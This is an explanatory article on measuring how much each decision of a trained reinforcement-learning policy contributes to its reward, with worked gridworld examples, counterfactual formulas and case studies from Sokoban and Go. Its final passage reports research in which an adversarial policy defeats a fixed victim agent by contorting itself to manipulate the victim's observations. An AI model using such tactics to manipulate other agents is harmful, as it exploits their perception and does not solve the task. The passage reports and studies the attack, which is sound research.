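# Telling which decisions of a trained reinforcement learning policy earn its reward and which only look strange

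## What an observer sees and what earns the reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number, the reward. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. For any complicated task it is usually a neural network with far too many parameters for a person to read. People who want to understand a trained policy therefore tend to watch it act, and some of what they see looks strange. They then have to work out whether the strange parts help to earn the reward.

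### A floor with lava

A small example with rules borrowed from the Farama Foundation's *Lava Gap* is enough to introduce the vocabulary. *Lava Gap* is a gridworld, a floor of squares on which an agent moves. The agent can turn left, turn right or go forward one square. The episode ends with a reward of 0 if the agent touches lava or runs out of time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), so each wasted step lowers the reward a little.

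Take the following floor, with a limit of 100 steps. A is the agent, facing right, L is lava and G is the goal.

```
.  .  .  .  L
.  .  L  .  L
A  .  L  .  L
.  .  L  .  L
.  .  L  G  L
```

Suppose a trained agent goes forward once, to the edge of the lava, turns left to face up, and goes forward twice to the top row. There it turns left three times, although one right turn would have pointed it the same way. It goes forward twice, through the gap, turns right, and walks four squares down to the goal. The episode takes 14 steps and earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.874.

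The state here is the agent's square and heading (and, strictly, the number of steps used so far, since the reward depends on it). A decision is a state together with the action the policy takes in it. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) defines the word the same way. The episode above contains 14 decisions.

The return is the total reward from some step onward, with later rewards discounted where the task says so:

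$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and no reward before the last step, the return on the lava floor is the final reward, 0.874. When the environment or the policy involves chance, the expected return is the average return over many runs. The value of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy.

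At the edge of the lava, for instance, the three actions have quite different action-values. Turning left gives 0.874. Turning right gives 0.856, because the agent then has to turn back and loses two steps. Going forward gives 0.

### Two questions about one decision

An episode of n steps involves n decisions, many of which may look unintuitive to an observer. It is unclear which of them contribute directly to the reward and how much each one adds. *Causal policy ranking* (McNamee and Chockler, 2021) describes this general problem, and *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024) opens by describing it in nearly the same words.

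With 14 decisions, one can work everything out by hand. Pouget and colleagues cut their Atari games off at 600 steps to save computing time, which still leaves up to 600 decisions per game. They conjecture that only a small subset of these does better than a simple default action, such as repeating the agent's last action. McNamee and Chockler likewise suspect that many trained policies are needlessly complex and that much simpler ones would do about as well. If they are right, most of what puzzles an observer makes little difference to the reward. This is still a hypothesis, and it has to be checked for each policy.

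Whether a decision changes the expected return is a separate question from whether a particular observer would have expected it.

A decision's contribution is the change in expected return when the agent takes the policy's action instead of a chosen alternative, called the comparison action. Once the comparison action is fixed, the contribution depends on the policy and its environment. A decision is idle if its contribution is zero or too small to matter. An odd-looking decision is one that a given observer would not have expected, whatever its effect on the reward, so whether a decision looks odd depends on the observer and what that person knows.

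Now give the lava floor an observer who watches a recording in which the agent and the goal are visible but the lava is not. This observer expects the agent to head for the goal. Let a contribution of less than 0.05 in either direction count as idle. The policy's single episode then supplies all four combinations:

| | The observer expected it | The observer did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The return depends on it | Turning right above the goal, with lava straight ahead. Going forward would have brought 0. Contribution: 0.874 | Turning left at the lava's edge, up and away from the goal. Going forward would have brought 0. Contribution: 0.874 |
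| The return hardly depends on it | Going forward halfway down the column that leads to the goal. Turning left would have brought 0.856. Contribution: 0.018 | The first of the three left turns in the top row. Turning right would have brought 0.892. Contribution: −0.018 |

The upward turn would stop looking odd if this observer could see the lava, but its contribution would not change. The contribution depends heavily on the comparison action. The upward turn is worth the entire return compared with going forward and 0.018 compared with turning right, so a contribution means very little unless the comparison action is stated.

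Someone also has to choose the threshold. The spin in the top row makes the return slightly worse, so a user who cared about speed would set a lower threshold and call the spin a fault.

Pouget and colleagues found something similar in a policy trained on another MiniGrid floor. In their heatmap of importance scores along the agent's path, the places where the agent had to turn scored higher than the stretches where it walked straight ahead. This is partly because their default action was to repeat the previous one. On a straight stretch, the policy's action is the same as the default, so replacing it changes nothing.

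### Why watching more episodes does not settle it

More recordings would not help an observer who has doubts about the upward turn. The policy above is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state, and the floor does not change, so every episode from this starting square repeats the same 14 steps. The observer sees a left turn at the lava's edge followed by a return of 0.874 every time, and never learns that going forward would have given a return of 0 or that turning right would have hardly lowered the return.

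The chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook treats this as a basic obstacle to estimating action-values. A deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so the other actions have no returns to average, and further experience does not improve their estimates. Recordings from other starting squares add new states, but still show only one action in each.

The chapter gives two solutions. One is to start episodes from chosen state-action pairs, so that every pair has some chance of occurring. The other is to use a policy that takes each action at least occasionally. For a trained deterministic policy, both amount to an intervention, in which we make the agent do something it would not have done by itself and continue the episode to see what changes.

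Some trained policies are stochastic, meaning they choose actions at random with certain probabilities, so the record of their behavior does contain alternatives. But it contains few examples of the actions that training has taught the policy to avoid. If a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stepping into the lava each time it reaches the edge, an observer would have to record about 10,000 visits to see it happen once.

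How often a state occurs is also a poor guide to which decisions earn the reward. In CartPole, where a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, an observer mostly sees the pole near the centre. But the scores that Pouget and colleagues computed were highest in states where the pole was close to falling.

People tend to make up a story that fits the recordings they watch. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) report doing this themselves. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top.

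They then tested which parts of the screen affected the policy's output. As the agent lined up the shot, hardly anything affected it except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They came to think that the agent was making a precise series of moves that works because the ball and opponent behave deterministically. Both accounts fit the same video, but neither shows how much any single paddle movement adds to the score.

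### Who needs to know

Someone debugging a policy has to search hundreds of decisions for a fault. Levin and Chockler argue that isolating the decisions with the most impact narrows the search. This is plausible, but neither they nor Pouget and colleagues ran a user study.

Pouget and colleagues rely on evidence from ordinary software, where programmers use ranked lists of suspicious statements to find bugs. One study they cite suggests that programmers don't follow the order of such lists, but a later, larger study found substantial benefits even from mediocre lists. Whether these findings apply to policies is an open question. Debugging is nonetheless a current use of explanation methods, and *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) compares methods by how much they help with it.

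Deciding whether to trust a policy is harder. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, ask whether an operator who cannot understand an agent's decisions should give it control of a nuclear fusion reactor. The operator cannot decide this from a good total reward alone. When a move looks odd, the operator has to judge whether it is a defect, a harmless habit or the reason the policy works. Overruling the move helps if it is a defect but can be disastrous if the policy depends on it. On the lava floor, an operator who distrusted the upward turn and sent the agent straight towards the goal would end the episode with no reward.

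An explanation can also give people unwarranted confidence in a policy. Pouget and colleagues see this as the main social risk of their method.

People who want to learn from a policy, such as a player studying a program that beats them, also need to know how much each decision contributes to the reward. Without that, they can't tell what to leave out, and a player who copies everything will copy the triple left turn along with the turn away from the lava.

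### Which inputs caused the action

Much of the work on explaining such policies focuses instead on which features of the input made the policy choose a particular action. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. It classes lists of critical states as one way of summarising the whole policy. *STACHE* (2025), a recent example of work on single actions, considers a taxi agent that suddenly turns into a wall. It maps the neighbouring states in which the policy would act the same way, which reveals the factors that the policy ignores.

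The best-known tool for this purpose is the saliency map, a heatmap laid over the agent's visual input. In the version by Greydanus and colleagues, one blurs a small region of a single frame and runs the network on both the original and the blurred frame. One then compares the two sets of raw action scores (the numbers that the network turns into action probabilities). The saliency of the region around pixel $(i,j)$ at time $t$ is half the squared distance between them:

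$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the blur in its last frame, and $\pi_u$ stands for the raw scores. Repeating this across the image gives the map.

The formula contains no reward, and computing it does not advance the game. A high score means that the policy's output is sensitive to that part of the picture. It does not measure whether the resulting action is worth anything. Greydanus and colleagues also map the network's estimate of the state's value, but that map measures the effect on the predicted return, not the actual return.

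Beechey and colleagues give an example that separates the two questions. A self-driving car follows road signs to its destination, and at the first junction the sign sends it right. Turning left would have taken it there by a route of the same length. The sign fully explains the turn but doesn't affect the distance travelled. So the decision has an obvious cause in the input but contributes nothing to the reward compared with turning left.

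Conversely, a policy that had memorised the route across the lava floor and did not use the lava squares in its input would show no saliency on them. Its turn at the edge would still be worth 0.874 more than going forward.

An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), made the point formally. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result among its contributors, in this case the features of the state. Applied to a policy, they explain each feature's contribution to the agent's decisions but not to its performance.

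A saliency map needs checking even when it is used only to show what a policy responds to. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 saliency-based claims about agents from 11 papers and found further experimental evidence for only 3.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map lights up around the tunnel, which is commonly taken as a sign that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues also tested this claim by mirroring the bricks from left to right, in one version together with the ball and the paddle. The bright region did not follow the tunnel to its new position. They conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by changing the game.

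## Measuring what one decision adds to the reward

On the lava floor, a decision's contribution was the difference in return between two runs of the episode, one with the policy's action and one with another. McNamee and Chockler give a general formula for this difference, which also covers policies and environments that involve chance. They calculate how much the expected return drops when a random action replaces the policy's own.

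### The formula

Suppose that at step $t$ the agent is in state $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$. The causal effect of this decision is

$$C(s_t,a_t) = V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0) - \mathbb{E}_{a'_t \sim \pi_{\text{rand}}(\cdot \mid s_t)}\left[V_{\pi,a'_t}(s_0)\right]$$

The episode starts in state $s_0$, and $\pi$ is the policy. The first term, $V_{\pi,a_t}(s_0)$, is the expected return from the start if the agent takes $a_t$ at step $t$ and follows the policy at every other step. The second term is the average of this return when the action at step $t$ is instead drawn at random from $\pi_{\text{rand}}$. The examples below assume that $\pi_{\text{rand}}$ draws every available action, including the policy's own, with equal probability.

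The formula doesn't use the policy's internals, so this is a black-box method. The user only needs to be able to run the policy.

Both terms include whatever the agent earned before step $t$, so the subtraction removes it. It also removes later rewards that the agent would have earned either way. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. An agent moves along a line of states, and in each one it goes up for a reward of 1 or down for a reward of 0. Both actions lead to the same next state. With ten steps left and a policy that always goes up, going up now has an action-value of 10 and going down has an action-value of 9. Both values include 9 points from later decisions, so the difference of 1 is what going up now adds over going down.

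Later rewards don't always cancel, because the replacement action may leave the agent in a different state, and the policy has to continue from there. A decision's contribution therefore depends on how well the policy recovers. Turning right at the edge of the lava adds only two steps because the policy turns back. If the policy could not recover from facing the wrong way, the same right turn would lose the whole reward, and the left turn would look far more important. A decision's contribution can also vanish if the policy doesn't follow it up. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that picking up a key means little if the policy never opens the door.

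### Hume, Lewis and Pearl

McNamee and Chockler trace their idea to the philosopher David Hume and cite his *Treatise* of 1739, but the relevant sentence is in his *Enquiry* of 1748. There he writes of a cause and its effect that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) calls this the first explicit counterfactual definition of causation and adds that Hume never developed it.

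In 1973, David Lewis proposed that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. He later extended this to cases involving chance, where the first event depends on the second if its chance would have been much lower without the second. When a task ends in success or failure, with a return of 1 or 0, the expected return is the probability of success. A decision's contribution is then very close to Lewis's comparison, except that it measures how much lower the probability would have been without the decision.

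Lewis compares a world with an event to a world without it, but an agent cannot leave a step empty. Even waiting is an action, and some environments don't offer it. The formula therefore needs a comparison action to replace the one the agent chose.

This kind of dependence misses some causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) repeats a standard example in which Paula poisons Victoria's tea, but Sharon shoots Victoria before the poison takes effect. The shot killed Victoria, even though she would have died without it. Trained policies often have a similar backup. The upward turn on the lava floor started the route that reached the goal, but its contribution is only 0.018 when the alternative is turning right, because the policy would have found its way back. A low contribution means that the policy could have done without the decision, but the decision may still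 have been part of how the agent got its reward.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl formalized the idea of an intervention. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an environment as a set of mechanisms, each of which sets the value of one variable. An intervention, written $do(x)$, replaces one of these mechanisms and leaves the rest unchanged. In the formula above, it replaces the policy's choice at step $t$, while the environment's rules and the way the policy chooses at every other step stay the same.

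A clinic example shows how far the result of an intervention can differ from a record of what people did. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Treatment 0 cures everyone below 0.4, and treatment 1 cures everyone below 0.3, which is one of the cutoffs the example's formula allows. The doctors give treatment 0 only to patients aged 0.8 or more, so the clinic's records show that nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of patients on treatment 1 do. But giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40%, compared with 30% for treatment 1.

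The records are misleading because they leave out age, which affects both the doctors' choice and the recovery. Pan and colleagues can skip most of these methods because they assume that the agent observes the full state, so nothing hidden affects both its action and its return. If the agent sees only part of the environment, something hidden may affect both. Someone with a simulator can avoid this problem by forcing the action.

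In Pearl's scheme, McNamee and Chockler's formula is about interventions, although they describe their method as counterfactual reasoning. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions about driving. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is about an intervention, while "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about a counterfactual, because the answer depends on how a particular drive that ended safely would have gone without the hard brake.

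In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, both questions have the same answer. When chance is involved, the answers can differ. Suppose the policy's action and the alternative each succeed in 90% of runs, so the decision's contribution is zero. The two actions may still fail in different runs, in which case up to one in nine of the policy's successes would have been failures with the alternative. The formula gives a decision's average effect, which may differ from its effect in the episode that someone is watching.

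### Why the advantage will not do

Reinforcement learning already has a standard way to compare an action with the usual one, the advantage. It is the action-value minus the policy's own average action-value in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the advantage as the benefit of picking an action once and then switching to the policy, relative to following the policy all along. Pan and colleagues go further and interpret the advantage as an action's causal effect on the expected return. With more than two actions, they note, it is unclear which one to compare with. They use an idea from Halpern and Hitchcock and compare the action with what would normally have happened, which here means whatever the policy does.

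This makes sense in training, where the goal is to find actions that beat the policy's current average, but it doesn't help judge the decisions of a finished deterministic policy. Such a policy takes its chosen action with probability 1, so the average is just the action-value of that action. The action's advantage is therefore zero in every state, whether it keeps the agent out of the lava or is a pointless spin.

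A little randomness in the policy hardly helps. Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, rewrites the advantage as

$$A(s,a) = (1 - \pi(a \mid s))\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}(s,\neg a)\big)$$

where $\tilde{Q}(s,\neg a)$ is the average action-value of the other actions, weighted by how often the policy picks them. Suppose one action leads to success 90% of the time and all the others 10% of the time. If the policy picks the good action half the time, its advantage is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If the policy picks it 97% of the time and the success rates stay the same, the advantage falls to 0.024. The action matters as much as before, but the policy has become surer of it. Suau argues that this shrinking is useful in training, because it keeps the commonest actions from dominating the updates. It also means that advantages logged during training are a poor guide to which decisions a policy depends on.

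The comparison therefore has to come from outside the policy. For an agent that has already reached state $s$, with returns counted from there, McNamee and Chockler's formula becomes

$$C(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} Q(s,a')$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions. This is the formula for the advantage with equal weights in place of the policy's probabilities.

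### Three states

The following numbers are made up for illustration. The agent has four actions in each state, and each action-value is the probability of success if the agent takes that action and then follows the policy.

| State | Action-values, policy's action first | Average | Contribution against a random action | Contribution against the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an odd-looking turn | 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0 |
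| B, an ordinary step beside lava | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| C, two safe actions and two fatal ones | 0.90, 0.90, 0, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

An observer would probably ask about state A, where the choice of action makes little difference to the reward. The step in state B looks unremarkable, but the policy's success depends on it. The policy's own action has an action-value of 0.90 in all three states, so this value can't be used to distinguish them. Nor can the action's advantage, which is zero in all three if the policy is deterministic. The advantages of the other actions differ between states. In state B, each is −0.80. Averaging them with the zero for the policy's own action gives −0.60, which is the contribution with its sign reversed.

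The choice of comparison matters most in state C. The agent's decision there looks nearly as important as the one in B when compared with a random action, but as unimportant as the one in A when compared with the best alternative. Both results are correct, because the agent must avoid two of the actions but doesn't need to take the particular one it chose.

The random average includes the policy's own action, which shrinks every contribution by the same proportion. If the random rule drew only from the other three actions, the contributions would be about 0.013, 0.80 and 0.60. The ranking stays the same as long as every state has the same number of actions. The sizes are harder to compare between tasks, because the contributions shrink by a quarter with four actions and by half with two, as in CartPole.

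### Which action to compare with

Computation can't settle which comparison is right. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot, dry weather. The neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. They would have lived if either the weather had been different or the neighbour had watered them. Some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, and others disagree. People can agree about what would have happened under other conditions and still name different causes, because they have different ideas of what is normal. Similarly, two people with the same table of action-values can rank a policy's decisions differently.

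A random action is useful for finding the states where it matters that the policy is in control, and it requires no knowledge of the task. McNamee and Chockler use it because they consider a random pick a "simple choice" that exists in many environments. Its main weakness is that the result depends on which actions are available. Adding four more fatal actions to state C would raise the contribution from 0.45 to 0.675, and adding four more safe ones would lower it to 0.225, even though the policy's action would be exactly as good as before in both cases.

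Repeating the previous action shows where the policy has to change course, which is natural for navigation. But any action that repeats the previous one then contributes zero, however dangerous the alternatives are. If the agent was already walking forward when it came to state B, its step beside the lava would score zero. The score also depends on how the agent arrived, so the same state can get different scores in different episodes.

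Replacing a decision with doing nothing tests whether the policy needs to act at all. In a static world, this makes almost every decision look unnecessary. If the lava floor had a "wait" action, waiting once would add one step and lower the reward by 0.009, and the policy would then carry on as before. All 14 decisions, including the turn away from the lava, would have a contribution of 0.009. But a car in a bend leaves the road if the policy does nothing for long enough, so nearly every movement of the wheel looks vital.

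CartPole has no such action, because the agent must push the cart left or right at every step. Using either action as the default would skew the results. Pouget and colleagues point out that if the default were "move right", states where the pole leans left would seem more important than states where it leans right, although the task is symmetrical.

Comparing the chosen action with the best alternative is the strictest comparison, and it suits someone who wants to know whether the agent needed that exact action. When the policy has picked the best action, the result is the action gap, the difference between the best and second-best action-values. The result is negative when the policy has picked a worse action, which makes this comparison good for finding mistakes. It is misleading whenever there are two good ways to do the same thing. In state C, it doesn't show that half of the actions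 are fatal. At the edge of the lava, where turning right is the best alternative, it makes the upward turn seem to add nothing. It also requires a value estimate for every action, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

Pouget and colleagues tested how much the choice of default action matters when their fault-localisation method ranks the states. They repeated their experiments with a random default instead of "repeat the previous action". A pruned policy keeps the original policy's actions only in the top-ranked states and uses the default elsewhere, and they counted how many of the original decisions it had to keep to recover 90% of the original performance. They report that the random default gave similar or slightly worse results and did not change their conclusions.

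Their detailed results show that the number of decisions a policy appears to need can change a great deal with the default, even though ranking decisions may work about as well overall with either one. With the original default, the pruned policy reached the 90% mark in 15 of the environments they compared. With the random default, the share of states it had to keep changed by 10 percentage points or less in eight of those 15. The share rose by 19 to 27 points in Assault, Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, and the pruned policy no longer reached the mark in Berzerk, Qbert and Riverraid.

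For an odd-looking decision, the most useful comparison is often with the action the observer expected. On the lava floor, the observer expected the agent to go forward, and the upward turn's contribution compared with that action was 0.874. *TalkToAgent* (2025) lets the user name the expected action by asking why the agent did not take action b instead of action a at a given time. The user can also continue the alternative over an interval, which helps when the policy would correct a single wrong action almost at once. Saulières lists six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one, and in some of them the user's question determines the alteration.

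### Counting from the start of the episode or from the state itself

The table of three states takes for granted that the agent has reached the state in question. McNamee and Chockler's formula counts from the start of the episode, where the agent may have little chance of getting there. If the random action applies only in runs that are in state $s$ at step $t$, all other runs cancel, and the two versions are related by

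$$C_{\text{start}} = \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s) \, C_{\text{reached}}$$

Here $P(s_t = s)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ at step $t$.

Suppose there is no discounting, the agent passes through state A in every episode, and it passes through state B in only one episode in 100. Averaged over all episodes from the start, the idle turn in A adds 0.01 to the reward and the step in B that saves the agent from the lava adds 0.006, so the idle turn now ranks higher.

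To explain a policy's average score, it makes sense to measure a decision's effect from the start of the episode, since a state that almost never comes up has little effect on the average. For studying accidents, it is better to measure from the state itself, because measuring from the start would put rare emergencies at the bottom of the list. Discounting further distorts measurements from the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, a decision at step 200 has only about 13% of the weight of the same decision at step 0, even when the later decision can ruin the episode.

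McNamee and Chockler's formula measures reward from the start of a run, but their ranking seems closer to measuring a decision's effect once the agent has reached the state. They adapt a scoring procedure that ignores runs in which the agent never visits the state, and they mention that a ranking may put states that are "important if visited but rare" near the top.

### Which reward to count

A decision's contribution is normally measured in the reward that the policy was trained on, but designers often care about other things too. If a driving policy is rewarded mostly for speed, swerving around a slow vehicle might earn a higher return than braking but also make a collision more likely. The swerve would then contribute positively to the trained reward, even though the designer would want to get rid of it.

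The formula also works with other quantities in place of the return. For a car, Pouget and colleagues suggest using whether it crashed, with "continue driving forwards" as the default. The highest-ranked decisions would then be those that most influenced crashing. *BXRL* (2026) makes the same substitution in a related method, which searches for the smallest change to a policy that would produce a target return. With a measure of collisions instead, the method might find that, to reach the target, the policy would have to slow down rather than speed up when another vehicle is close ahead.

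Researchers have also trained value estimates for many reward functions at once, so that they can score the same action for several goals. With a simulator, it is easier to run the policy on from the decision, record the trained reward and the collisions in the same runs, and calculate the decision's contribution to each. A decision that raises the reward but also causes more collisions works against what the designer wants, although a designer who looked only at the reward would mark it as worth keeping.

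### The test on twenty lava floors

McNamee and Chockler tried their ranking in twenty MiniGrid environments where the agent has to reach a goal without falling into lava. They compared it with the fault-localisation ranking, which scores states by how often runs succeed or fail when the agent keeps or replaces its action there.

Exact contributions can be calculated only for very simple policies, so there is usually no correct ranking to check against. The researchers instead tested rankings with pruned policies. They started with a policy that acts at random in every state, then restored the original actions in a growing share of the top-ranked states, without retraining. A good ranking should recover most of the original reward with few states restored. They plotted the recovered reward against the share of states restored and against the share of steps on which the agent used the original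 policy.

The two rankings did about equally well. McNamee and Chockler call the results preliminary and acknowledge that their method did not improve performance overall.

A tie on this test is weak evidence about the accuracy of the contributions, because a ranking does well if it puts the right states near the top, even if the numbers behind it are badly wrong. Lava floors may also be too easy a test to distinguish the methods, since a step into lava ends the episode and any sensible score should identify the states where that can happen. The procedure also differs from the formula, which changes one action and follows the policy everywhere else. The adapted procedure uses mutant runs, in which random actions replace the policy's in a whole set of states, and the paper does not explain how to separate the effect of one decision from the effects of the others.

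They argue instead that the method is more direct and easier to interpret. This is fair, because a contribution of 0.60 means that the agent would succeed 60 percentage points less often if it took a random action in that state. A fault-localisation score has no such unit and is useful only for ranking states. They also hope that more advanced causal methods could be built on this one, including methods that find combinations of decisions that matter together. The formula can miss these combinations because it changes one decision at a time.

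## When strange behaviour earns reward and when it does not

The formula for a decision's contribution does not include how strange the decision looks to people. Finding out how strangeness and contribution are related requires a separate measure of strangeness and experiments that intervene on behaviour that scores high on it.

### Measuring how odd a decision looks

A natural measure of how strange an action looks is the probability the observer would have given it. The board game Go has enough records of human games to estimate this. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, and Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to the web page *Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, this number came from the part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict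 professional players' moves.

A low probability alone doesn't make an action odd. If an observer thinks that 200 moves are equally good, each has a probability of 0.5%, and none of them would be a surprise. It is better to compare the action with the one the observer thought most likely:

$$O(s,a) = \log_2 \frac{\max_{a'} p(a' \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)}$$

Here $p$ is a model of what the observer expects. The most expected action scores 0, an action half as likely scores 1, an action a quarter as likely scores 2, and so on. If the likeliest human move in AlphaGo's position had a probability of 40%, move 37 would score about 12.

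The score depends on the observer. On the lava floor, an observer who can't see the lava might assign a 90% probability to going forward and 5% to each turn, so the upward turn scores 4.2. The same turn scores zero for an observer who sees the lava and expects the turn.

The formula contains no reward, so a brilliant move or a blunder could score 12. Google DeepMind calls move 37 pivotal. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. This suggests that the move was good, but it could still have contributed little if the move a professional would have expected was nearly as good. Measuring its contribution would require playing on from both moves and comparing the win rates. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. But famous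 moves are a biased sample, because people remember the strange moves that came before a win.

Few tasks have a good model of what people would do. Scoring actions one at a time also misses behaviour that is strange only as a sequence. For example, a single step left or right looks normal, but an agent that keeps stepping left and right without getting anywhere looks strange.

### Walking in circles in Sokoban

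*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent that pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1. Placing a box on a target adds 1, removing it subtracts 1, and finishing the level adds 10. The agent sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. This reduces its reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged, yet the agent still does it after two billion steps of training.

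The researchers suspected that the agent was gaining time to compute. Its network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. Each step lets it update that memory again before an irreversible push.

By a rough calculation, this could increase the agent's reward. Suppose the agent either solves a level in 30 steps or places three of the four boxes and reaches the 120-step limit. Without discounting, the first outcome earns 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 and the second 3 − 12 = −9. A six-step circle lowers the reward by at most 0.6, so it is worthwhile if it makes success at least 3 percentage points more likely. The training discount of 3% per step penalises delay further, so the real threshold is higher.

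Most of the 13,702 circles recorded on medium-difficulty levels began in the first five steps of a level, when the most reward is still at stake. But an agent might also circle at the start for no good reason, so timing alone is weak evidence that the circles earn reward.

The researchers then gave the agent time to compute without moving. They repeatedly showed the network the same image and discarded its chosen actions, so its memory changed but the board didn't. Six of these "thinking steps" at the start removed about 75% of the early circles and raised the success rate by 4.7%. On levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

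They also made the agent take N thinking steps whenever it was about to walk a circle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as it had after the real circle for at least 30 steps, the length of the median solution in the training set. The remaining levels are hard to interpret, since a different path may solve a level just as well.

Evidence also comes from a probe, a simple model that the researchers trained to read the agent's planned box movements from the network's internal activity. They scored the plan by how well it matched what the agent later did, with 100% as a perfect match. When a circle began, the plan scored 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other episodes. The plan improved by 0.96 points per step during circles, compared with 0.60 elsewhere. At about the same time, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*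 (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found such plans in an agent of the same type. The two studies used similar probes and shared an author, so they aren't independent. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by changing the plan inside its network, so the plans affect what it does.

Finally, Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent with an extra action that did nothing. They kept the penalty for a move at 0.1 and varied the penalty for waiting between 0.05 and 0.1. The lower the penalty for waiting, the more the agent waited, but the total number of steps it spent circling or waiting stayed roughly constant. The researchers describe performance as similar across these versions, although the share of levels solved went from 70% to 60%.

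The time was useful, then, and the walking was mostly just a way to get it. What a circle adds to the reward depends on what replaces it:

| What replaces the circle | What the circle adds, without discounting |
|---|---|
| Waiting for as many steps at the same cost | About 0 |
| Waiting for as many steps at half the cost | About −0.05 per step |
| Going ahead at once, with a bad plan | Up to about 20 if the agent would otherwise lock the level |
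| Going ahead at once, with a good plan | −0.1 per step |

Replacing a single step of the circle with another harmless step would show almost nothing, because the network would still get its time.

The result also depends on counting the network's memory as part of the state, because the memory changes while the agent circles. If the state were only the board, a circle would start and end in the same state and couldn't achieve anything. Restarting this agent from a saved board for testing therefore requires restoring its memory too. Otherwise, the test will be of an agent that has not yet had time to plan.

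For comparison, the researchers trained a network without memory, which has to work out its plan from scratch at every step. Extra steps don't improve its plan, so circling doesn't help. If such a policy were deterministic and returned to the same board, it would repeat the same steps until time ran out.

The original agent also circles when there is nothing left to plan: once it has locked a level, it walks around until the time limit. Each step then reduces its reward by 0.1 whatever it does, so circling is no better or worse than any other move that leaves the boxes alone. An observer could easily mistake this for the useful circling at the start, so a finding about one circle may not hold for others that look like it.

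Some detours are wasteful. On a custom level with two equally good routes, the agent took three steps to the right, came back and went left. When the researchers edited its internal plan to favour one route, it took that route directly.

### Falling over to win

The Sokoban agent acts alone, but when there is an opponent, strange behaviour can earn reward by affecting the opponent's decisions. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied this in contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept a trained runner fixed, which they call the victim, and trained new blockers against it.

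The resulting blocker never stands up. It falls to the ground and lies there in contorted positions, and it wins 86% of the time, while a normally trained blocker wins 47%. Its postures work by affecting what the runner sees, not by physically getting in the runner's way. The researchers tested this by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's view with a constant, typical starting position, while leaving the blocker's behaviour and the physics the same. The runner then won 99% of its contests.

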